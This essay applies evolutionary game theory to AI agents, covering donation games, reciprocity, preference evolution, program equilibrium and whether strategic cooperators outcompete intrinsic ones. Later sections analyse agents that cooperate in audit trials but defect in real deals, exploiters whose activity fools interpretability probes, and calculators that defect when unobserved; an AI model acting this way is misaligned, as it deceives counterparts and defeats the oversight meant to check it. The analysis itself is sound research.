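# Would AI agents that value cooperation for its own sake survive competition?

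## What it means to value cooperation, and what it means to be evolutionarily stable

Evolutionary game theory studies how types of agent become more or less common when each one's success depends on which others it meets. Biologists developed it to explain animal behaviour, and economists later applied it to preferences, asking whether people who care about others could compete with people who care only about themselves. The same question arises for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal with little supervision, such as trading, writing software or bargaining for a user. Some of these agents may cooperate because they value cooperation itself. Others will cooperate only when it benefits them, or will take whatever they can get. If the agents that earn more also multiply more, those that value cooperation might not last.

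In the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents chooses whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If both help, each gains 2 points. If neither helps, both get 0. If only one helps, it loses 1 point and the other gains 3. Each agent does better by defecting (withholding help) whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect.

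Now suppose the agents meet at random, once, with no memory of earlier meetings. A share *x* of them help everyone, and the rest are exploiters, which accept help and never return it. Both types receive help with probability *x*, worth 3*x* on average, but only helpers lose 1 by helping. Exploiters therefore earn exactly 1 more than helpers at every value of *x*. In a population that is 90% helpers, a helper earns 1.7 on average and an exploiter 2.7. Because of this advantage, exploiters multiply until no helpers are left, even though everyone then earns 0, compared with 2 in a population of only helpers.

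### Why an agent cooperates, and with whom

An agent is intrinsically cooperative if its goals include cooperating or the other party's gain, so that it cooperates even when defecting would give it a higher payoff. A strategic cooperator cares only about its own payoff and cooperates when it calculates that doing so will increase that payoff. Whom an agent cooperates with is a separate matter. Unconditional cooperators help everyone, while conditional cooperators help only those who meet some test, such as having helped last time. All four combinations are possible, so an intrinsic cooperator may be selective about whom it helps, and a strategic one may help everyone.

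A coding agent that cares whether other agents' projects succeed, and fixes bugs for any agent that asks, is an intrinsic, unconditional cooperator. A purchasing agent that cares just as much that its suppliers get a fair deal, but refuses to trade with a supplier that has cheated it, is an intrinsic, conditional cooperator. A trading bot that shares price data with whichever bots shared data yesterday, only because this raises its own profits, is a strategic, conditional cooperator. More oddly, a strategic agent can cooperate with everybody. For example, a translation agent might answer every query because vetting the askers would cost more than serving the freeloaders among them. If each answer became expensive enough, the agent would start vetting or stop answering.

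On an ordinary working day, nobody could tell the purchasing agent's motives from the trading bot's. Their motives lead to different behavior in the last deal before a supplier closes down, or in a deal that no one will audit. They also do so when incentives change, because a strategic cooperator that calculates it would gain more by defecting will behave exactly like an exploiter.

### From values to payoffs to numbers

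Selection acts on values indirectly. An agent's values drive its behaviour, the behaviour earns material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which values become more common. A material payoff is what an interaction adds to an agent's resources or to the number of its copies, whatever the agent cares about. An intrinsically cooperative agent may be content to have helped an exploiter, but its material payoff is still minus 1. It is less clear for AI agents than for animals who does the selecting and what multiplies. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) makes the same distinction for humans: social preferences may be the proximate explanation of why people cooperate, while evolutionary models are used to look for the ultimate explanation of why people came to have such preferences.

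Two agents that behave alike in every situation that comes up will therefore earn the same payoffs, even if their motives differ, and selection will not favour one over the other. Values affect the outcome when they change what an agent does, or when other agents can recognise them and respond.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated a two-step process of this sort. Pairs of players met repeatedly, and each player adjusted its strategy towards an objective. A selfish learner adopted a change only if it raised its own payoff. The rival learner tried both to raise the pair's total payoff and to narrow the gap between the two payoffs, and it put more weight on the gap when the gap was large. When cooperating gave the partner 2 points and took 1 from the cooperator, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation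 in about 6% of runs, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. When the rival learner replaced one of them, most pairs reached cooperation. The rival learner cooperated occasionally, at some loss to itself, until it found a conditional strategy that made cooperation the best reply even for a selfish partner.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the objectives themselves compete on long-run payoffs. Selfish learning won when objectives and strategies changed at a similar pace, but in many of the games it was no longer stable when objectives changed more slowly than strategies. Concern for the other party can therefore benefit the learner materially. The result is less encouraging for altruism without a concern for equal payoffs, since that concern is what protects the learner from exploitation.

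### Two ways to say that a type wins

The replicator dynamics are the standard description of how types grow and decline in a population. If *x* is a type's share, *f* its payoff and *F* the average payoff, the share changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *F*), so it grows when the type earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. In the one-shot exchange, helpers earn 3*x* − 1 and the population average is 2*x*, so the helpers' share changes at the rate −*x*(1 − *x*), which is negative for every mixed population. The ratio of helpers to exploiters shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, so a population that starts with 99% helpers has 99% exploiters a little over nine units later. The rule assumes an effectively infinite population, in which chance has no effect.

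The other tool, evolutionary stability, tests only whether a type, once common, can keep newcomers out. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, sought to explain why fights between animals of the same species usually stop short of serious injury, and argued that restraint benefits the individual animal as well as the species. E(S,T) is the payoff to strategy S when it meets strategy T. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either S earns more than T when the partner plays S, so that E(S,S) > E(T,S), or the two earn the same against S but S earns more when the partner plays T, so that E(S,S) = E(T,S) and E(S,T) > E(T,T).

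While T is rare, nearly everyone's partner is an S, so how each strategy does against S matters first. If they tie there, S must do strictly better than T in the rare meetings with T. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the one-shot exchange because a defector among defectors gets 0, while a lone cooperator among them gets -1. Cooperation is not, because a cooperator among cooperators gets 2, while a lone defector among them gets 3.

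### Meeting again

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between two parties who meet repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's last move, which nothing described so far allows. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

Let δ be the chance that two agents meet again after any given round. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An exploiter that meets tit-for-tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing after it. Reciprocity therefore beats exploitation when 2/(1 − δ) > 3, or δ > 1/3. For any cost *c* and benefit *b*, the condition is δ > *c*/*b*. This requirement is mild, because a pair with a one-third chance of meeting again can expect to play only one and a half rounds.

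However, strategic cooperators must be uncertain about when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not reason this strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that they play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. The argument does not apply to an intrinsically cooperative agent, because it does not need the prospect of future rounds to cooperate in the current one.

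Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. A lone tit-for-tat player among exploiters loses 1 to each of them in the first round and gains nothing later. If δ is three quarters, so that pairs meet four times on average, reciprocators earn more than exploiters only when they make up more than a sixth of the population. In very long games, the first-round loss hardly matters, and a single reciprocator does slightly better than chance. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculated that one tit-for-tat player would have a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of 100 defectors, compared with 1% by chance alone.

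### How reciprocators lose their guard

With four rounds on average and the payoffs above, each strategy on the left earns these totals against the strategies along the top:

| | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Always cooperate | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| Always defect | 3 | 12 | 0 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, everyone earns 8, and a lone exploiter earns 3 and dies out. A mutant that always cooperates also earns 8, because nobody around it defects and it never needs a defence. Selection neither favours nor opposes this mutant, so its share of the population rises or falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. The mutant may even have an advantage. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit-for-tat has to spend energy interpreting its partner's last move, which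 an unconditional strategy doesn't need to do.

If luck carries the unconditional cooperators past five ninths of the population, a newly arrived exploiter earns more than 8 on average, because it collects 12 from each of them, and exploiters begin to spread. Under the replicator dynamics, exploiters take over completely if reciprocators made up less than a sixth of the population when the invasion began. If there were more reciprocators, exploiters spread at first and then decline. From a start of 80% unconditional cooperators and 20% reciprocators, exploiters climb to about 64% of the population, run out of unconditional cooperators to exploit, and then lose to the reciprocators, which finish with about 97%. Real populations are finite and receive new mutants all the time, so they will not follow these curves exactly.

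Mistakes speed up the loss of vigilance. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Over a long game with occasional mistakes, their average payoff falls to the mean of the four possible payoffs, here 1 per round instead of 2. Unconditional cooperators never get into these cycles of retaliation, and Baek and colleagues found that they can easily invade a population that tit-for-tat has taken over.

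The motive for cooperating makes no difference to this sequence. An intrinsically cooperative agent that checks whom it is dealing with is as safe as a strategic one that runs the same check, and exploiters get in when that check is missing. Strategic cooperators carry an additional risk, because one that notices its partners forgive everything has good reason to start exploiting them, even if no mutant arrives.

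### No strategy is stable for good

Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, argued that strategies of this kind are evolutionarily stable. But Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy (a fixed rule that does not randomise) is evolutionarily stable. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) note in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that this result depends on allowing different sorts of mutants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simpler argument for the same conclusion. For any strategy S, there is another strategy that differs from S only in histories that never occur when the two strategies play each other or themselves. All the payoffs are therefore equal, so S fails Maynard Smith and Price's second condition,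 which requires a strict advantage.

The two sides were using different definitions. If the second condition requires only that S do at least as well as the newcomer, tit-for-tat passes. But with enough repetition, so do strategies that produce any level of cooperation, from none to full. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak defended part of Axelrod's case by comparing how large an invasion it takes to overturn each strategy. Strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once can withstand invasions approaching half the population, and no strategy can withstand larger ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a series of small invasions, like the sequence above, can gradually weaken a strategy and overturn it.

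García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that this instability affects every equilibrium of the repeated game, cooperative or not. In each one, some neutral mutant can spread by drift and let in a strategy that could not have invaded alone. For example, a population of exploiters, which always defect, can drift into suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, because the two behave identically among exploiters. Once suspicious players are common, a newcomer that cooperates twice before it starts copying can invade. It loses 1 in the first round but draws its partner into cooperation, and in the four-round example it earns 5, while two suspicious players earn 0 from each other.

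In García and van Veelen's simulations, which place no limit on how complex a strategy can become, populations cycle between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions account for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium once the population exceeds 500, and for up to all of them at 1,000. They conclude that cleverer strategies would not escape the cycle, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated they are. This conclusion matters for AI agents, which might otherwise seem able to reason their way out of the cycle.

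Boyd's later paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, describes an exception. A pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-tat fails that test because a player would do better to forgive a partner's mistake than to retaliate.

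A population can also spend most of its time cooperating even when cooperation is not evolutionarily stable. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated donation games in which the helper gives up 95% of what the recipient gains, far harsher terms than the one third assumed here. With 1,000 players, strong selection and mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, the population cooperated nearly all the time. Cooperation still typically broke down through drift, as reciprocators became too lenient, but in large populations mutation slowed this drift by maintaining a mixture of strategies, and shortened the spells of defection by supplying new reciprocators. In populations of 100, more mutation made the cooperative spells shorter. The results also depended on the kind of mutation. Nowak's mutations favoured strategies that almost always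 or almost never cooperate after a given outcome. When he drew new strategies evenly from the whole range instead, the population reached full cooperation far less often.

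## When other agents can tell what an agent values

Tit-for-tat doesn't work when two agents meet only once, and an exploiter then earns 1 point more than a cooperator that helps everyone. That advantage can disappear if the cooperator can tell what the other agent values before deciding whether to help, because it can then help only other cooperators.

Economists study this possibility with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Each agent has preferences and does whatever best serves them, given what it knows about its partner. Selection acts on these preferences, whereas in ordinary evolutionary game theory it acts on fixed strategies. Behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences do, and most of this literature, including Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), treats it as adjusting infinitely faster.

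The results of these models depend mostly on observability, meaning how reliably agents can tell what another agent values. In a single random meeting, a hidden preference affects only its owner's behaviour, so any departure from maximising material payoff lowers the owner's payoff. A visible preference also affects how other agents treat its owner, which can raise the owner's payoff by more than the departure lowers it.

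### Why a conscience can pay

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to. An article in Prospect explains that her promise is unconvincing because she would lose nothing by breaking it once she is free. Schelling suggested that she confess a terrible crime of her own, so that each could testify against the other. Most victims have no such crime to confess, so they cannot make a believable promise, and both sides suffer as a result.

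The economist Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that emotions can commit people to actions that will later seem unattractive, and he modelled tastes that develop for this reason. For example, blushing embarrasses a liar, but people who are known to blush have an advantage over people who can lie with a straight face when a deal depends on trust. Similarly, somebody who would feel guilty about cheating gives up the profits of cheating but gains the business of everyone who can see that the guilt is real.

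An agent that cooperates only for strategic reasons cannot get this benefit from a one-off exchange. If others can see what it values, they can tell that it will defect, because defecting gives it a higher payoff. It would do better if it had a conscience, but knowing this does not give it one. In this setting an agent gains from valuing cooperation for its own sake, whereas in repeated games a strategic agent can get the same payoff as one with a conscience by behaving the same way.

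The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* rejects the game theory behind Frank's account. It interprets Frank as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization, which holds that a rational agent adopts a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Critics of Gauthier reply that an agent that still wants the highest payoff will defect when it has to choose. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice but a smaller one for a theory of selection. Under the indirect evolutionary approach, cooperators have evolved preferences that cooperation satisfies, so they never act against their own preferences, even when defecting would bring them a higher material payoff.

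### How accurate recognition has to be

Few signals of character are perfect. Suppose cooperators help only agents they believe are cooperators. They recognise a cooperator with probability *p* and mistake an exploiter for one with probability *q*. Cooperators make up a share *x* of the population. Each time one helps, it loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*.

When two cooperators meet, each gives help with probability *p* and receives it with probability *p*, so each gains *p*(*b* − *c*) on average. When a cooperator meets an exploiter, it loses *c* with probability *q*. Its average payoff over all meetings is therefore *xp*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *x*)*qc*. An exploiter gains only from cooperators that misjudge it, which gives it *xqb*. Cooperators earn more than exploiters when

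*x* > *qc* / ((*p* − *q*)(*b* − *c*)).

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is *q* / (2(*p* − *q*)). If cooperators recognise each other 90% of the time, each earns 1.8 in a population almost entirely of cooperators. The table shows what a lone exploiter would earn there, and the share of the population that cooperators need to have an advantage.

| Chance of mistaking an exploiter for a cooperator | Cooperators earn more above this share | Lone exploiter's payoff among cooperators |
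|---|---|---|
| 0 | any share | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.25% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | no share is enough | 1.8 |

Cooperators take over if their share of the population starts above the threshold, and exploiters take over if it starts below. Recognition therefore protects an established group of cooperators better than it helps the first few, who lose *q* on average each time they meet an exploiter. Once *q*/*p* reaches 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two thirds here, no starting share is large enough for cooperators to take over. Cooperators can tolerate poorer recognition when help is worth more to the recipient. If it were worth 10 instead of 3, the threshold at *q* = 0.5 would fall from 62.5% to about 14%.

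Failing to recognise a cooperator does less harm than mistaking an exploiter for one. If cooperators recognised each other 60% of the time, and still mistook exploiters for cooperators 10% of the time, the threshold would rise only from 6.25% to 10%. Cooperators would miss many chances to help each other, but exploiters would gain nothing from those missed chances.

Judging character may also take effort. According to Living Economics, a teaching site, one consequence of Frank's argument is that a society will contain more defectors when detecting character takes more effort. Suppose that a perfectly accurate check lowers a cooperator's score by 0.2 points per meeting, and that cooperators who skip it help whoever they meet. Skipping saves 0.2 points but loses 1 whenever the partner is an exploiter, so checking is worthwhile only while exploiters make up more than 20% of the population. Exploiters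 multiply when they are rarer than that, because cooperators stop checking, but they earn nothing once they are common enough for cooperators to check again. If cooperators adjust quickly, a population that starts with enough of them settles at about 20% exploiters, and everyone earns 1.4 points on average instead of 2.

In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, the political scientist James Fearon (2013) found a similar interdependence when people pass themselves off as members of another social group. The amount of mimicry depends on how hard others try to detect it, and their effort depends on how much mimicry there is. When checking takes effort, some exploiters therefore tend to remain, because a population without any would have no reason to look for them.

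### Visible and hidden values

Those cooperators follow a fixed rule. In the indirect evolutionary approach, the rule has to come from what an agent wants. Suppose an agent values mutual cooperation at 1.5 points above its material payoff of 2. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.5 to the agent, more than the 3 it could get by defecting against a cooperator, so it wants to cooperate if it expects its partner to cooperate. If it expects its partner to defect, it prefers to defect too, because cooperating alone would leave it 1 point worse off. The agent is therefore an intrinsic, conditional cooperator.

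If everyone's values are visible, two agents that value cooperation can cooperate and earn 2 each, while selfish agents get 0 from everyone. The preference for cooperation then spreads, whatever share of the population starts with it. Two agents with this preference could still get stuck in mutual defection, because neither wants to be the only one to cooperate.

If values are hidden, agents that value cooperation have to act on their estimate of the whole population. They prefer to cooperate when more than two thirds of the others will. While they make up more than two thirds of the population, they cooperate, and the selfish agents defect and earn 1 point more than they do. Their share therefore falls to two thirds, at which point they stop cooperating and everyone earns 0. After that, their share changes only by neutral drift, so the preference can survive for a long time without affecting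 what anyone does.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) generalised both cases. Its model allows every possible preference over the outcomes of a game, pairs agents at random, and varies the probability that an agent observes its partner's preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that only efficient outcomes can survive when preferences are perfectly visible, and that self-interested behaviour is robust when they are completely hidden. An outcome is efficient here if agents of the same kind could not do better by all playing differently, so in the donation game the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation.

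Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when preferences are hidden, agents that care only about their own material payoff are stable in a large set of environments. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, explain that this result depends on agents interacting in groups that are small relative to the population, so that they remain very uncertain about whom they will meet. An earlier version of Ok and Vega-Redondo's paper found that when preferences are visible, those that take account of others' payoffs could displace purely selfish ones, and could do so from any starting point if the groups were large enough.

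When agents can see each other's values only some of the time or imperfectly, accuracy matters more than frequency. Dekel and colleagues found that even rare observation of a partner's true preferences can destabilise mutual defection. The threshold formula gives the same result. If cooperators see their partner's values clearly 1% of the time and help only then, *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0. Cooperators earn very little, but exploiters earn nothing. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replaced the rare clear signal with an almost uninformative one and found that mutual defection is stable again, however often the signal arrives. In the formula, *p* and *q* are then nearly equal, and no share of cooperators is large enough.

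The claim that only efficient outcomes survive depends on what agents can have preferences about. Dekel and colleagues considered preferences about what happens in the game, and Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics later let preferences depend on the partner's type as well. Heller and Mohlin report that almost any symmetric outcome can then be stable when agents can fully see each other's values, provided it gives them a higher payoff than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile partner. For example, a population that cooperates half the time, for a payoff of 1 per meeting, could persist because it punishes every newcomer with different values, including those that would always cooperate. Agents that discriminate between types tend to be stable in this setting, while selfish agents, which do not discriminate, typically are not.

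The other qualification concerns agents in fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers. Tu and Juang showed that when these agents can see each other's values perfectly, neither side can gain from a change to a stable outcome without the other losing. Their guarantee is weaker when visibility is almost perfect, because an outcome can then persist even though one side could do better without making the other worse off.

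### Handshakes and mimics

Arthur Robson showed in 1990 how cooperators might get started in a population of exploiters. His mutants carry a signal, which biologists and economists call a secret handshake, that the exploiters either do not notice or cannot profit from. The mutants cooperate with each other and defect against exploiters. They earn 2 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet an exploiter, so they never do worse than the exploiters around them. This case is the top row of the table, where cooperators never mistake an exploiter for one of their own and can spread from any starting share.

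Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that results of this kind are vulnerable to mimics, which display a preference for cooperation and then defect. A mimic that gives the handshake in a population of handshakers earns 3, while the handshakers earn 2 from each other. If true cooperators recognise each other only 90% of the time, a perfect mimic earns 2.7 and a true cooperator 1.8. Once most agents use the old signal dishonestly, cooperators can start again only with a signal that the incumbents do not already use.

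Samuelson and Robson concluded that a theory of visible preferences is incomplete until it explains why signals of preference stay honest. Heller and Mohlin made a start with a model in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each agent has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other agent's preferences perfectly and can make that agent believe anything about the move it intends to make. If it fails, or if the two are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play accordingly.

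Heller and Mohlin looked for populations in which a small group of newcomers cannot earn more than the incumbents. In the prisoner's dilemma there is at most one such outcome, in which everybody cooperates and nobody has the sophistication needed to deceive. It is stable when the gain from defecting against a cooperator is no larger than the payoff an agent loses by being sophisticated, divided by its chance of deceiving the simplest agents. The gain is 3 − 2 = 1 in the exchange used here. If sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.6 per meeting and deception works half the time, the ratio is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. If it lowers the payoff by 0.4 with the same success rate, the ratio is 0.8 and the population has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and a less cooperative mixture of simple and sophisticated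 agents.

The cooperators in Heller and Mohlin's proof are indifferent between cooperating and punishing when they face another cooperator, and they strictly prefer to punish anyone else. The proof relies on these agents reliably cooperating with each other and punishing everyone else, but it doesn't require them to care about their partner's welfare.

Heller and Mohlin assume a very powerful form of deception, and they expect cooperation to remain stable if deceivers were weaker. Their result depends more on their other main assumption, that agents always see each other's preferences when nobody is deceiving them. If agents see them only some of the time, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable however hard deception is, and so is every other outcome.

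This result is worse for cooperators than the recognition threshold suggests, because the threshold only covers competition between cooperators and exploiters. Heller and Mohlin require cooperation to withstand newcomers with any preferences. For example, a newcomer might pass for a cooperator as often as a real one does but give only half as much help. With 90% recognition, it earns 2.25 among cooperators that earn 1.8. A population might therefore be safe from exploiters and still gradually lose its cooperation to agents that are slightly less generous than they appear.

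### Programs that read each other

A program can sometimes read another program directly, whereas people have to infer character from faces, words and records. In *Program equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both earn 2. A player that switches to any other program gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch, even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

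A mimic can't exploit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because copying the whole text also copies the cooperation. But this test is brittle. Two such programs will defect against each other if they differ by a single comment or come from different developers, even when both are meant to cooperate.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that respond to what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they have enough time to search, even if they share no code. This may seem to require an infinite regress, since each program's choice depends on a proof about the other, but Löb's theorem, a result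 in logic, shows that it doesn't. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would cause each of them to cooperate, so such a proof exists and each program can find it.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that help everyone, so it is open to the same drift as tit-for-tat. PrudentBot, a stricter program from the same paper, also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test and earns −1 among PrudentBots instead of 2, so it cannot spread among them by chance. But PrudentBot prevents this drift by exploiting harmless agents, which many developers might not want their own agent to do.

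In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld replaced proof with simulation. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. Because each simulation has a chance ε of ending immediately, two such programs do not simulate each other forever. At ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average, and it always ends in cooperation. An exploiter gets help only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.15. Cooperating with this program is the better choice if (1 − ε)*b* > *c*. For tit-for-tat the condition was δ*b* > *c*, so the chance of being simulated, 1 − ε, replaces the chance of meeting again, δ.

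None of these programs needs to value anything. A developer that cares only about profit would benefit from submitting one, because the program is bound in a way the developer could not be. Readable code can therefore give strategic actors the kind of commitment that Frank thought required a conscience. Where such code is available, intrinsically cooperative agents lose their special advantage in one-off exchanges, though they can still cooperate on the same terms as everyone else.

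Language models can now write and interpret programs like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs instead of moves, and each side could read the other's code. They tested how well models could predict what a program would do, and studied the programs that models wrote in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs were cooperative, while others were payoff-maximising or deceptive. Even with open code, the error rate *q* stays above zero if the reader can misjudge what the code will do.

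### Why readable weights are not yet readable values

An agent built on a language model is harder to read than any of these programs. Its behaviour comes from weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, and these contain no readable rule for when the agent will cooperate. Another agent could have a complete copy of the weights and still not know what they will produce in a new situation. Agents with the same weights can also pursue different goals under different instructions, so the other agent would need to see the prompt, memory and tools too.

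Identity is easier to verify than values. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that two files of weights are the same, which is enough for Tennenholtz's rule to work between copies. A digital signature can show which company issued an agent. Neither shows whether the agent will keep a bargain. The inspector also needs assurance that the file it examined is the one now running, and that the agent has not altered its values since.

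Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, could make agents' values more visible. Suppose a probe recognises cooperative agents 90% of the time and mistakes exploiters for them 10% of the time. According to the formula, cooperators using it need to make up only 6.25% of the population to have an advantage. But the 10% error rate applies to the exploiters that existed when the probe was built. If agents that pass the probe earn more, selection favours exploiters whose internal activity looks cooperative. If the error rate rose to 60%, the probe would no longer protect cooperators, whatever their share of the population.

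An inspector can also run a copy of an agent through thousands of trial deals, which is impossible with a human trading partner. This should catch exploiters that defect indiscriminately. It works less well against an agent that can tell trials from real deals, because that agent can cooperate in every trial and defect in real deals. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem by giving the simulated program the same input that the real one receives. Deals that depend on private messages, live data or large sums of money are much harder to reproduce exactly.

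Deception may take fewer resources for AI agents than Heller and Mohlin had in mind. They expect sophistication to use up resources because brain tissue needs energy and because a learner with limited capacity neglects other skills when it practises deception. For a language model, much of the ability to deceive comes with a general understanding of language and of other agents, which its developer pays for anyway. A developer can also reuse a disguise. If a disguise takes 10,000 points to train and is used in a million meetings, it takes only 0.01 points per meeting. Even if it works just one time in ten, that is 0.1 points per success, far less than the 1 point gained by defecting against a cooperator.

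Inspectors can spread their costs in the same way. If one audit costs 10,000 points and a million counterparties rely on the result, each check also costs 0.01 points, and by the earlier arithmetic exploiters would settle at about 1% of the population. But that calculation assumed a perfectly accurate check, and when everyone relies on the same audit, exploiters only have to learn to pass one test.

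## Cooperating from conviction or from calculation

Cooperators can protect themselves from exploiters by recognizing them, since exploiters behave differently. A strategic cooperator is harder to recognize because it defects only when it expects not to be caught. If those defections earn it slightly more and all else is equal, strategic cooperators should slowly replace agents that value cooperation for its own sake.

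### The argument for the calculator

The argument needs four premises:

- A calculator cooperates wherever cooperation pays, so it earns as much there as an intrinsic cooperator does.
- Some encounters are safe, in the sense that nobody will find out about a defection or be able to respond to it, and defecting in them adds to its payoff.
- It can pick out the safe encounters at no cost.
- Other agents treat it exactly as they treat an intrinsic cooperator.

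Suppose defection is safe in 2% of encounters. Among cooperators, a calculator earns 2 points in 98% of its encounters and 3 in the rest, for an average of 2.02. An intrinsic cooperator earns 2. The gap stays at 0.02 however common calculators become, because defecting earns 1 point more whatever the partner does. Calculators would therefore take over, but slowly. They would need about 460 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to 99%, whereas exploiters with a 1-point advantage needed about nine. By the end, calculators would be defecting on each other in the safe encounters, and everyone would earn an average of 1.96.

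Safe encounters exist, but their number must vary a great deal between agents. They may be very rare for an agent whose messages all go into a shared log and very common for one that trades with anonymous accounts.

However, calculators miss some of the ordinary gains from cooperation. When both sides know which round is the last, two calculators defect in every round, while two intrinsic cooperators still earn 2 per round. If more than 1% of a calculator's encounters were fixed-term deals that collapsed this way, the loss would cancel its advantage of 0.02.

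### What calculation costs

To find the safe 2%, a calculator has to work out who is watching, whether the partner will come back and what records the deal will leave. If this work reduces its payoff by more than 0.02 points per encounter, the calculator earns less than an agent that simply cooperates.

But the calculator does not have to analyze every encounter fully. Suppose a full analysis lowers its score by 0.1 points, while a crude rule (no contract, anonymous partner) lowers it by almost nothing and picks out 5% of encounters, including all the safe ones. Analyzing only those lowers its score by 0.005 points when averaged over all encounters, and it earns 2.015.

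Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, modelled agents that can save effort on thinking in this way. The agents played some prisoner's dilemmas once and others repeatedly. An agent could follow its intuition, which gave the same response in both cases, or give up some of its payoff to work out which kind of game it was in and respond accordingly. The amount it had to give up varied at random from one decision to the next. When selection favoured deliberation, the deliberating agents cooperated by intuition and used thought to identify the one-shot games, where they defected. Selection never favoured agents that used thought to overcome an impulse to defect.

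In the donation game, defecting against a stranger saves 1 point. If 30% of encounters are with strangers who will never return, an agent that cooperates by habit gains from checking whether a stranger will return whenever the check uses up less than 0.3 points. As checking uses up fewer points, the agent checks more often and detects more of the one-shot games. The successful agent in Bear and Rand's model therefore cooperates from habit only some of the time, and it would calculate in every encounter if thinking used up few enough points.

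*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* argues that part of this result depends on how the effort that deliberation takes is distributed. With other distributions, selection can also favour agents that defect by intuition but cooperate after deliberating when a relationship will continue. Deliberation then increases cooperation, but only where cooperation serves the agent's own interest.

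Evidence from people doesn't settle which pattern is more common. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people under time pressure gave more to a common pot, as expected if their first impulse is to cooperate. In a large replication, Bouwmeester et al. found a gap of about 10 percentage points when they counted only the participants who kept to the time limits. They also analyzed all participants, and the combined results are consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation and the gap coming from a bias in who kept to the limits.

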